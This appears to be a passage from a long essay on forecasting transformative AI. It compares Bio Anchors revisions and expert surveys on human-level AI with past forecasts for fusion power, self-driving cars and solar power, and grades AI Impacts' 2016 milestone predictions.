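In 2022 Cotra concluded that she had also set the starting point too low, because a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as her reference chip, big companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and developers were using more of each chip's capacity. At her original growth rate, a tenfold head start equals less than two years of growth.

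Her model also omitted the effects of rising research investment and of AI speeding up AI research. She had mentioned both, but neither affected the dates. In 2022 she moved her median from 2050 to 2040, partly because she now included them. In the comments on that update, a reader asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, since newer data suggested about one year.

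It is less clear how much of the error in the final date came from the growth rates. Astral Codex Ten reports that using Epoch's rates in Davidson's model brings its forecast forward to 2030. In Crox's account, however, the new growth rates moved the date for automating the whole economy only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, which suggested that full automation would require 2 × 10³² operations instead of 10³⁶. Together, the two changes moved the date to late 2028. Crox's average across different scenarios was 2030.

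That second change supports a harsher verdict on Bio Anchors. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the hard part was estimating how much computation advanced AI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten, the anchors mattered less, because the extreme ones roughly cancel out and leave an average close to the most plausible one. Crox's estimate of 2.5 percent was hard to test, and nobody can measure the real requirement until someone builds the AI. Epoch's measurements show that Cotra's growth rates were too low, but they do not prove that 2050 is too late.

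They do show that the model was overconfident. Cotra's estimates of the required computation spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, yet she used single values for how fast prices would fall and algorithms would improve. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, criticized this choice and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. A range of growth rates would have given more probability to early dates, even with the same central estimates.

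### Will the accelerants last?

Some of these accelerants cannot continue indefinitely. If the cost of the largest training run rises 2.5-fold a year from $400 million in 2025, it will reach $300 billion, about 1 percent of the US economy, in roughly seven years. Crox expected growth in computation to slow around 2030, because each developer would then need to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. A forecaster who extends the recent boom for decades would therefore expect AI too early.

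Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that slower growth in computation would also slow progress in algorithms. They study time horizons, METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. Time horizons and training computation have both grown exponentially since 2019. In the authors' model, spending on computation also drives progress in algorithms, so slower growth in computation leads to proportionally slower growth in time horizons.

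The usual answer is that AI's help with research may sustain progress as spending slows. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) predicted that growth in computation would probably slow in about four years. But it estimated that by then AI might do month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability, and automation might be speeding up AI research substantially. In the extreme version of this, AI keeps improving its own software ever faster without more computation. Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes this won't happen, so it cannot settle whether it will. The speedup estimated in November 2026 suggests that AI's help is already significant, but not that it could replace growth in computation.

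Chip supply also showed little sign of slowing by late 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of that year as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. However, one quarter of growth at one supplier is weak evidence about chip supply in the 2030s.

Even a temporary accelerant can have a lasting effect, because developers keep the progress they have made. In the earlier example of a milestone that requires a million-fold increase, suppose effective compute grows 10-fold a year for four years and then 3-fold a year. Developers reach the milestone in about 8 years, compared with 10 years at a steady 4-fold a year. If growth instead falls to 2-fold a year after the first four years, they take almost 11 years, and a forecaster who ignored the boom and assumed steady 4-fold growth would have predicted the milestone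 slightly too early.

A temporary spending boom also changes the shape of a forecast. In 2022 Cotra gave transformative AI a 35 percent chance by 2036, 50 percent by 2040 and 60 percent by 2050. That is nearly 4 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, but 1 point a year in the 2040s. When readers questioned the drop, she answered that the boom could not last unless it led to transformative AI, and that each year's chance would fall once spending grew more slowly. The end of the boom is therefore a reason to expect less progress afterward, but not a reason to lower the chance that transformative AI arrives during the boom.

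## Forecasts for fusion, self-driving cars and solar power

Forecasters have repeatedly expected fusion power and self-driving cars too soon, but solar power has grown several times faster than official outlooks projected. People who doubt early dates for advanced AI often point to fusion and self-driving cars, and argue that if technology forecasts are generally too early, AI forecasts probably are too, but solar power is a counterexample to that pattern.

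### Fusion predictions since the 1950s

A fusion power plant would make electricity from the reaction that powers the Sun, in which light atomic nuclei join and release energy. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that fusion would supply electricity within a couple of decades. According to Modern Power Systems, when someone asked Bhabha about two years later how much longer it would take, he answered "Twenty minus two," which kept to his original date.

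Few later forecasters kept to their original dates as consistently. The predictions below come from Power Magazine; Arnoux (2014), *When fusion was almost there*; Science News, *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*; and Rowberg (2000), *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, a history written for US lawmakers.

| Made in | Forecaster | Milestone | Predicted date |
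|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | US Atomic Energy Commission | Commercial fusion | 25 years away |
| 1950s | Amasa Bishop, head of the US program | Full-scale power-producing device | Within 10 to 20 years |
| 1967 | US Atomic Energy Commission | Scientific feasibility | 1977 or 1978 |
| 1968 | Scientist quoted in Science News | Fusion power | Within 30 years |
| 1971 | US Atomic Energy Commission | Scientific feasibility | 1980, with adequate funding |
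| 1980 | US Congress | Demonstration reactor | 2000 |
| 1984 | US Department of Energy | Practical fusion power | 40 to 50 years away |
| 1990 | Advisers to the Department of Energy | Commercial fusion | 2025 |

A common test of scientific feasibility is breakeven, a reaction that releases more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. By 1999 the best tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that hold the hot fuel in magnetic fields, had released about 60 percent as much energy as they used for heating. The National Ignition Facility in California passed breakeven in December 2022, using lasers. Counting from 1967, that took 55 years, about five times the predicted 10 or 11. The 1971 forecast was 9 years, assuming adequate funding, and the actual time was 51. The other forecasts in the table were for power-producing reactors, which nobody has built yet, so their errors are either still growing or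 not yet known.

In *Fusion power's future*, the physicist Peter Turchi (2022) recalls a pattern in 60 years of briefings. When the research programs were 10 years old, briefers said a fusion reactor was 10 years away, and when the programs were 20 years old, they said it was 20 years away. A forecaster who knew only a project's age might reasonably make the same forecast, though the briefers presumably thought they knew more. The forecast would be reasonable because someone who comes across a project at a random moment has an even chance of being in the first half of its life, so the time remaining is as likely as not to exceed the time already spent.

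Some observers were less hopeful. Time reported from an early meeting in New York that physicists thought practical fusion power was decades or perhaps generations away. General Electric demonstrated a small fusion device at the 1964 World's Fair, but a year later the company judged an economical power station unlikely in the foreseeable future. GAO (1979), the auditing arm of Congress, warned lawmakers not to rely on fusion for the country's near- or medium-term energy needs. People remember the optimists better, partly because pessimists rarely name a specific year that can later prove wrong.

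At least one dated fusion forecast was close. In 2010 the inventor Danny Hillis predicted a breakeven fusion reaction by the end of 2020, and Long Now, the foundation he started, notes that it came two years after that deadline.

### A plan whose dates depended on money

The US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) gives the government five options and sets out how the arrival of fusion would depend on spending.

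| Funding level | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research at an arbitrary level | Might never be built | Not given |
| Moderately expanding | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Up to a point, a faster program was cheaper, because the laboratories would have fewer years of running costs. ERDA analyzed the aggressive option in the most detail. At that level of funding, the reactor's date could fall anywhere between 1995 and 2005, depending on experimental results. The level of funding made a much bigger difference, since the reactor could be ready in 1990 with the most money and never with the least.

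Rowberg lists what Congress actually provided. Converted into 1978 dollars, the appropriations soon fell far behind the plan:

| Fiscal year | Needed for a reactor in 1998 | Needed for a reactor in the early 21st century | Provided by Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $410 million | $303 million | $325 million |
| 1982 | $755 million | $403 million | $322 million |
| 1985 | $686 million | $415 million | $273 million |
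| 1990 | $746 million | $613 million | $173 million |

From 1980 on, Congress gave fusion less each year than even the moderately expanding program required. By 1998 it had provided about $4.5 billion, or 29 percent, of the $15.5 billion needed to have a reactor that year. In 1980 Congress passed a law that set a goal of 2000 for the reactor, but it never appropriated the money the law authorized.

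Counting 1998 as a failed forecast is therefore unfair. ERDA had warned that a program funded at an arbitrary level might never produce a practical system, and the country funded fusion in roughly that way.

Lack of money doesn't explain everything, however. After inflation, US funding for magnetic fusion rose more than sixfold between 1972 and 1977. Congress paid for the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor expecting it to break even, but it never did. Rowberg also notes that researchers repeatedly postponed the experiments meant to demonstrate feasibility.

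ITER, a giant tokamak that 35 nations are building in southern France, looks even more like a case of the planning fallacy. According to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026), construction began in 2010 with a target of 2018 for first plasma, an early test of the machine. In 2016 the project moved the target to 2025. It now aims to begin fusion with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in 2035, though the machine will not generate electricity. The planned wait has grown from 8 years to 25, although the dates are not strictly comparable because deuterium fusion is a harder milestone than first plasma. Europe delivered its last section of the reactor vessel in October 2026, 16 years after manufacturing began.

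Funding and progress also affected each other. In Rowberg's account, Congress became less willing to pay once it realized in the 1980s that a power plant was still several decades away. By then, energy had also become a less urgent political issue. A forecast of when fusion would arrive, rather than when it could arrive with ideal funding, should have allowed for politicians losing interest. Anyone who quoted 1998 without its condition was giving a date that was far too early.

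The funding shortfall is enough to explain why no American demonstration reactor was running in 1998. The delays at ITER suggest that a fully funded program would also have been late, though nobody can say by how much.

### Fusion in late 2026

Private investors are now providing much more of the money for fusion. *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (nuclear-news, 2026), which excerpts a Financial Times article, reports that fusion start-ups raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, compared with $3.3 billion in all of 2025. But no fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than its facility consumes.

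Commonwealth Fusion Systems may be the next to pass breakeven. In August 2026 its chief executive said that SPARC, its demonstration tokamak, was about 80 percent complete (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). The company expected to start operating SPARC within months, according to its blog (Shankland, 2026, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*). SPARC is designed to release more than ten times the energy used for heating, so it could fall well short of that target and still break even.

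Commercial dates are more doubtful. Gibney (2026), in *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid*, reports that Commonwealth and its rivals Helion Energy and TAE Technologies all promise commercial plants by the early 2030s. Helion has said it will supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). But Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found the company quietly hedging on its timeline in September. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, said that nobody would connect a fusion plant to the grid in the next five to ten years. Neither he nor the start-ups are neutral, because he works for a publicly funded project that is running late and they need investors.

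### Promises about self-driving cars

Lack of money is a poor excuse for the delays to self-driving cars. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that the industry had already spent about $100 billion. Its leaders had made some very specific promises:

| Promised in | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, head of Google's project, aimed to make sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driver's license in four and a half years | Google's successor company, Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
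| December 2015 | Elon Musk said Tesla would have complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla began a small robotaxi service in 2025, with employees in the cars to monitor them |
| August 2016 | Ford said it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride service by 2021 | Ford closed down its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| November 2017 | General Motors planned a large robotaxi service in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, and GM stopped funding the service in 2024 |
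| March 2018 | Waymo said up to 20,000 Jaguars would join its service from 2020, enough for a million trips a day | Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026 |
| April 2019 | Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had none that year |

The best of these companies were not very late in launching a first, limited service. Waymo opened in Phoenix about a year after the date Urmson's remark implied, and Cruise was about three years late. The forecasts of large-scale service were much less accurate. Waymo now provides half a million rides a week, or about 71,000 a day, which is 7 percent of the million a day it hoped its Jaguars would make possible.

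Skeptics could also be wrong. In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, worried about the hype, published dated predictions, which he reviews in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022). He did not expect a driverless taxi service to pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked before 2032, even within a limited part of a major US city. Waymo was offering roughly that in San Francisco by 2024, so on a plain reading his date was about eight years too late. Brooks has argued that such cars are less independent than they look, because people in remote offices help them when they get stuck.

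Waymo's cars now appear to be much safer than human drivers. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars had 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. But in November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a closed construction zone, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and it stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide.

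Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had been using freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas and continued to drive on city streets. But the problem was not new, as Waymo had recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June, before the ban, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026).

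### Why the last rare situations took longest

In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98 percent of the trip while they worked the pedals. That figure could make the technology look closer to finished than it was. The researchers had to steer for the remaining 2 percent, about 50 miles, and a taxi with the same limitation would still need a driver.

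Each further improvement requires more driving than the last. If a car makes some kind of mistake once every 1,000 miles, engineers will see it almost every day, but they must drive about a million miles to see a mistake that happens once every million miles. Showing that they have fixed it takes even more driving. To be 95 percent sure that a car fails less than once in N miles, they must drive about 3N miles without a failure, because a car that failed once every N miles would have only a 5 percent chance (e⁻³) of getting that far.

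| Acceptable failure rate | Failure-free miles needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| One in 1,000 miles | 3,000 |
| One in 1 million miles | 3 million |
| One in 100 million miles | 300 million |

American traffic kills about one person for every 92 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (*Driving to Safety*, 2016) calculated that a fleet would therefore have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers by this measure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Waymo had driven roughly 275 million miles by the middle of 2026. It could show an advantage in injuries sooner, because they are much more common than deaths.

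Simulators can reduce the need for real driving, but only for situations engineers have thought to simulate. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and GM gave up on its robotaxi service 14 months later.

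Every car in a robotaxi fleet also runs nearly the same software, so other cars may soon repeat one car's mistake. If a Waymo drives into a construction zone, the state has reason to restrict the whole fleet, whereas the police can deal with a human driver individually. A robotaxi company can therefore have an excellent average safety record and still lose access to freeways over a rare error.

### Solar power forecasts that were too late

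The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes a yearly outlook for the world's energy. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The Economist's *The exponential growth of solar power will change the world* (2024) notes that the world passed that figure in 2016. That took 7 years instead of the projected 21. The agency's 2010 outlook projected 180 gigawatts by 2024, but installers reached that total by January 2015, according to a review by Metayer, Breyer and Fell (2015).

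The world installed nearly 600 gigawatts of solar power in 2024, according to the industry group SolarPower Europe. That one year's installations were more than twice the total the agency had projected for 2030.

The agency repeated its mistake for years. Its outlooks showed annual installations staying near their latest level, even though installations had been growing rapidly and each outlook started from a higher level than the one before. The IEA defends its main scenarios by saying that they show what would happen if governments kept to the policies they had already adopted or announced, and are not forecasts.

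This resembles the defense of ERDA's fusion plan, except that here the unmet condition made the forecast too late rather than too early. Fusion missed ERDA's 1998 date because Congress did less than that date required. Solar power came sooner than the IEA forecast because governments did more to support it than the agency had assumed, including German subsidies and Chinese support for factories.

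Falling prices, as well as new policies, explain the growth. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20 percent each time the total number ever made has doubled. Growth from 23 to 244 gigawatts is about 3.4 doublings, enough to cut the price by a little over half. Cheaper panels attract more buyers, whose purchases make panels cheaper still. A forecaster who assumes yearly installations will stay flat underestimates this accelerant, even if no government changes its policy.

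Academic models also underestimated how fast the cost of solar power would fall. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of the decline between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 percent a year, and none was above 6 percent. The actual rate was 15 percent a year. Over ten years, the average projected rate would reduce the cost by about a quarter, while the actual rate reduced it by four-fifths.

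### Studies of many forecasts

The forecasts for fusion and solar power are famous partly because they were so wrong, so we can't infer from them how technology forecasts usually turn out. A few researchers have checked larger collections of forecasts.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) examined 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by the end of the 20th century in a list published in 1967. Fewer than half arrived in time, but about 80 percent of those in computing and communications did. Albright connected this higher rate with the long, steady fall in the cost of the underlying technology.

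Forecasts about meat grown from animal cells did much worse. In *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, Neil Dullaghan (2021) of the research group Rethink Priorities collected 273 predictions, many from companies in the business. Of the 84 whose dates had passed, 9 had come true. Another 40 were due at the end of 2021 and also looked wrong.

Neither study could easily have found that forecasts predict dates that are too late, though both seem to show that forecasts predict dates that are too early. Kahn and Wiener listed only things they expected by 2000, so one that arrived in 1975 counted as correct. Published predictions about cultured meat have a similar problem, because companies that expect to sell a product soon have good reason to announce a date, while people who think it is impossible or very distant seldom give one.

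Fye and colleagues (2013) found in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time until an event as to underestimate it. Forecasts made with quantitative methods, such as extrapolating a trend, were more accurate than those based on judgment, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

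This is the best evidence against a general rule that technology forecasts run early. It is also more relevant to AI than the cultured meat study, because that study covered only one product, whose makers were raising money. The same people can also err in different directions. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament made predictions that were too late for AI but too early for some climate technologies.

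### What makes a technology late or early

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has compared thousands of them with their original budgets. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner give average cost overruns for 25 types of project, after inflation. These are some of them:

| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% |
| Olympic Games | 157% |
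| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Information technology | 73% |
| Rail | 39% |
| Roads | 16% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Solar power | 1% |

These are overruns in cost, not time, but the two often go together because workers on a late project must be paid for longer. Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute the differences to repetition. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, and builders who have installed the first hundred know how long the next hundred will take. A nuclear plant is usually one enormous object with many parts that must fit together, so its builders have little chance to practice. ITER is an extreme example, because its builders will have waited 25 years for their first fusion results, while a panel factory can try out an improvement in days.

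AI is closer to solar power in this respect. Its chips are mass-produced, and developers train new models every few months, quickly apply what they learn to the next one, and can copy a trained model at almost no cost. But they also need buildings, power lines and chip factories, and these construction projects can run late. Information technology projects also carry a risk of very large overruns, since most stay fairly near their budgets but 18 percent overran by at least half, and those averaged an overrun of 447 percent.

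The second difference is in what counts as success. Adding solar panels is always useful, even if some of them fail, and a forecaster can track the total as it rises. A driverless robotaxi has to handle nearly everything it meets before it is useful at all. A score on an AI benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks, is like the solar total because partial success counts. The models that reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad solved five of the six problems, and missing the sixth caused no harm.

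Some jobs tolerate mistakes better than others. An AI system that does each step correctly 99 percent of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. This may not matter when the work is easy to check. If a system succeeds on half its attempts, five independent attempts will produce at least one success 97 percent of the time, and a programmer can often run a test to find out which one worked. A surgeon or a driver can't make several attempts and keep the one that succeeds. Forecasts of when AI will write software should therefore be less prone to the robotaxi error than forecasts of when it will do every job, since the second milestone includes whichever jobs turn out to be hardest.

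Regulation distinguishes the technologies less clearly, because robotaxis need permits, which a state can suspend, and solar farms need permission too. How much developers can do before they need anyone's approval matters more. A panel maker can improve its product in its own factory, while a robotaxi company has to do much of its learning on public roads. AI companies can likewise use each new model in their own research straight away, so forecasts of AI speeding up research are less likely to be too early than forecasts of AI transforming medicine or law, though regulators could change that.

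Fusion and AI both depend on growing investment in a way that solar panels mostly did not. ERDA's dates required spending to grow quickly for years before there was anything to sell, and AI trends depend on developers spending more each year on computing power. AI companies already have paying customers, so they depend less on their funders' patience than fusion researchers did. Even so, a forecast that extends the growth in computing power into the 2030s assumes that investors will keep paying for it, and it should include some chance that they will decline to, as Congress did with fusion.

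## Predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s

People have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since the 1950s. Changes in the predicted dates are evidence about bias in the forecasts, even when those dates have not yet passed. Forecasts moved later after the 1960s, when progress disappointed researchers, but most have moved earlier since 2020.

### Early optimism

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early predictions and read them in context for Open Philanthropy, found that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people now often exaggerate how much hype there was.

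Some early researchers expected advanced AI within a few decades. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines and setting off an explosion of scientific progress. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. That date was 16 years later than his first, although only 8 years had passed.

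Other famous predictions are weaker evidence. People often quote Simon's 1960 claim that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. But Simon also expected people to keep an advantage in some manual jobs and in face-to-face service, so Muehlhauser thinks it is unclear whether Simon meant human-level AI. In 1970 Life magazine reported that Minsky expected a machine as intelligent as an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. The article contained errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and claiming that a Stanford robot that had trouble with corridors could explore the Moon for months.

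In 1972, in the earliest known survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50 years. Fifty years had passed by 2022, so the first two groups, a majority, were too early, though the last group could still be right.

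After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might come soon. Muehlhauser knew of only three published predictions by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that do one narrow job such as configuring a computer order. Even then, senior researchers worried about hype, and in 1984 they held a panel to warn colleagues of a coming "AI winter." Moving a modern researcher's forecast later because predictions from the 1960s were too early may therefore repeat a correction the field has already made.

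In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, warned that most prophecies were "far too conservative" because people tend to extend trends in a straight line, while science tends to grow exponentially.

### A collection of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analyzed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Experts disagreed widely with one another, and their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and old predictions that had already failed.

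The comparison with non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so people such as Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who had made them:

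| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

People trying to build general AI were the most optimistic. The planning fallacy could explain this, but so could self-selection, since people who already think general AI is near are more likely to choose to work on it.

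The collection is a poor guide to what a typical expert believed. In a version with 65 forecasts by individuals, Muehlhauser found that 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, notes that the predictions span about a century, so many must be wrong, but their average could still be informative. The group also found that, except for the very oldest, old and new predictions had similar distributions. It treats this as weak evidence that forecasters were not learning much from events.

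### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey avoids some of these problems because the researchers choose whom to ask, instead of relying on people who chose to publish a date. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. The median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040.

AI Impacts has since run larger surveys under a stricter definition. It defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the next two. In 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts invited everyone who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading AI conferences.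 In 2023 it added four more conferences and journals.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labor by | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The researchers got these dates by turning each person's answers into a probability distribution and then averaging the distributions. Each 50 percent date is therefore the median of the averaged distribution, not the date given by the middle respondent.

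The date for HLMI moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The wider pool of respondents does not explain the change, since people from the old and new venues gave similar answers. If anything, the low response rate may have made the 2023 date slightly too late. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than the others. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

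The wording of the question had a larger effect than those 14 months of progress. In 2023, half of the respondents gave the years by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of arriving, and on average they put the 50 percent point 17 years away. The other half gave the chance of HLMI arriving within 10, 20 and 50 years, which put the 50 percent point 34 years away. Wording does not explain the 13-year shift, however, because AI Impacts had used the same mixture of wordings in 2022, when the combined answer was 37 years.

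Forecasts for full automation of labor were much later. The question asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used them. This should come no later than HLMI, or soon after it, because occupations consist of tasks. Yet in 2023 the average forecast put it 69 years after HLMI. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but differences between the questions may have contributed. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the automation question followed several others about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver. Some people may also have forecast when machines would be adopted, despite the instructions.

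If the two milestones are nearly the same, at least one of the dates must be badly wrong, and a critic could use the survey to argue for either bias. The 2116 date would make most AI companies' forecasts look far too early. As a third method, Grace and colleagues asked respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own field had come since they joined it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 more years, which is much closer to the HLMI answer.

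### Grading the 2016 survey's milestones

In 2016 AI Impacts also asked experts about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high school history essay. Alexander graded the answers in June 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, six milestones had come earlier than the median prediction and six were late. The only result outside the experts' 90 percent range was for the video game Angry Birds, where they had been too confident that AI would beat people. He called the accuracy "mind-boggling." For instance, the experts had predicted that AI would write the history essay in 2023, and he judged that it did.

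The 2022 survey's forecasts were much worse. It included the same milestones, and by June 2023 nine had arrived before their new predicted dates while none had been late. AI had reached several of them before the survey began. An AI program had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but respondents predicted this for 2027. Another five milestones arrived with ChatGPT, about three months after the survey, though respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

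Alexander suspected that many respondents had picked a wait that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date. The writer Charles Platt similarly observed that forecasts always put advanced AI about 30 years away, a pattern now called Platt's law. If respondents had given the same wait in 2022 as in 2016, the predicted date for every milestone would have moved six years later. The median milestone moved three years later, halfway between that and keeping the original date.

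The first survey's even score also depended partly on when Alexander graded it. In 2023, a milestone predicted for 2026 could have been met early, but it was too soon to count it as late. Nearly all of those dates have now arrived, so a fairer grading is possible. The table lists the 21 milestones he judged unmet and the years the 2016 survey predicted for them. Several of the verdicts are debatable.

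| Position in late 2026 | Milestones |
|---|---|
| Met decades early | Proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals (2066); matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest (2051) |
| Arguably met at about the predicted time | Translating as well as a fluent amateur (2023); recognizing an object after seeing one picture (2024); reading aloud like a person (2026); imitating a Taylor Swift song (2026) |
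| Late | StarCraft (2020); Angry Birds (2020); beating novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play (2021); folding laundry (2021); telephone banking (2022) |
| Hard to judge | Go after studying only 50,000 games (2024); and, all predicted for 2026, learning a language from subtitled films, playing an unfamiliar game, beating the best Atari players, winning a 5-kilometer race with a robot, assembling any Lego set, writing a Top 40 song, and working out the physics of a virtual world |
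| Not yet due | Deciphering a language from something like the Rosetta Stone (2036); writing a best-selling novel (2046) |

The milestones that missed their forecast dates would still count as late even if AI has achieved them since 2023. Some of the others are hard to judge because the survey was about what a leading lab could do within a year if it tried, and few labs care about training an AI to play Go from a limited number of games.

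The experts had predicted 28 of the original 32 milestones for 2026 or earlier. When Alexander graded the list, about nine had arrived by roughly their predicted dates, or 13 counting four arguable cases. If the median predictions were well judged, about half of the 28, or 14, should have arrived by their predicted dates. Another eight are hard to judge and could raise the total to as many as 21, so the near-term dates look either about right or somewhat too late.

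The mathematics forecasts were decades too late. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest, 26 years before the date predicted in 2016. In May 2026, 40 years earlier than forecast, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about distances between points in a plane, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, May 2026).

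Researchers were still making this mistake in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Grace and colleagues found that researchers expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top journals and 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture came less than three years later.

These misses matter for HLMI because it is also a distant milestone. The experts did fairly well with milestones they expected within ten years, but two of the four they placed further away arrived decades early. The comparison is limited because both of those are in mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer. HLMI also requires physical work, and several of the physical milestones have been slow.

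### Metaculus and a 2026 expert panel

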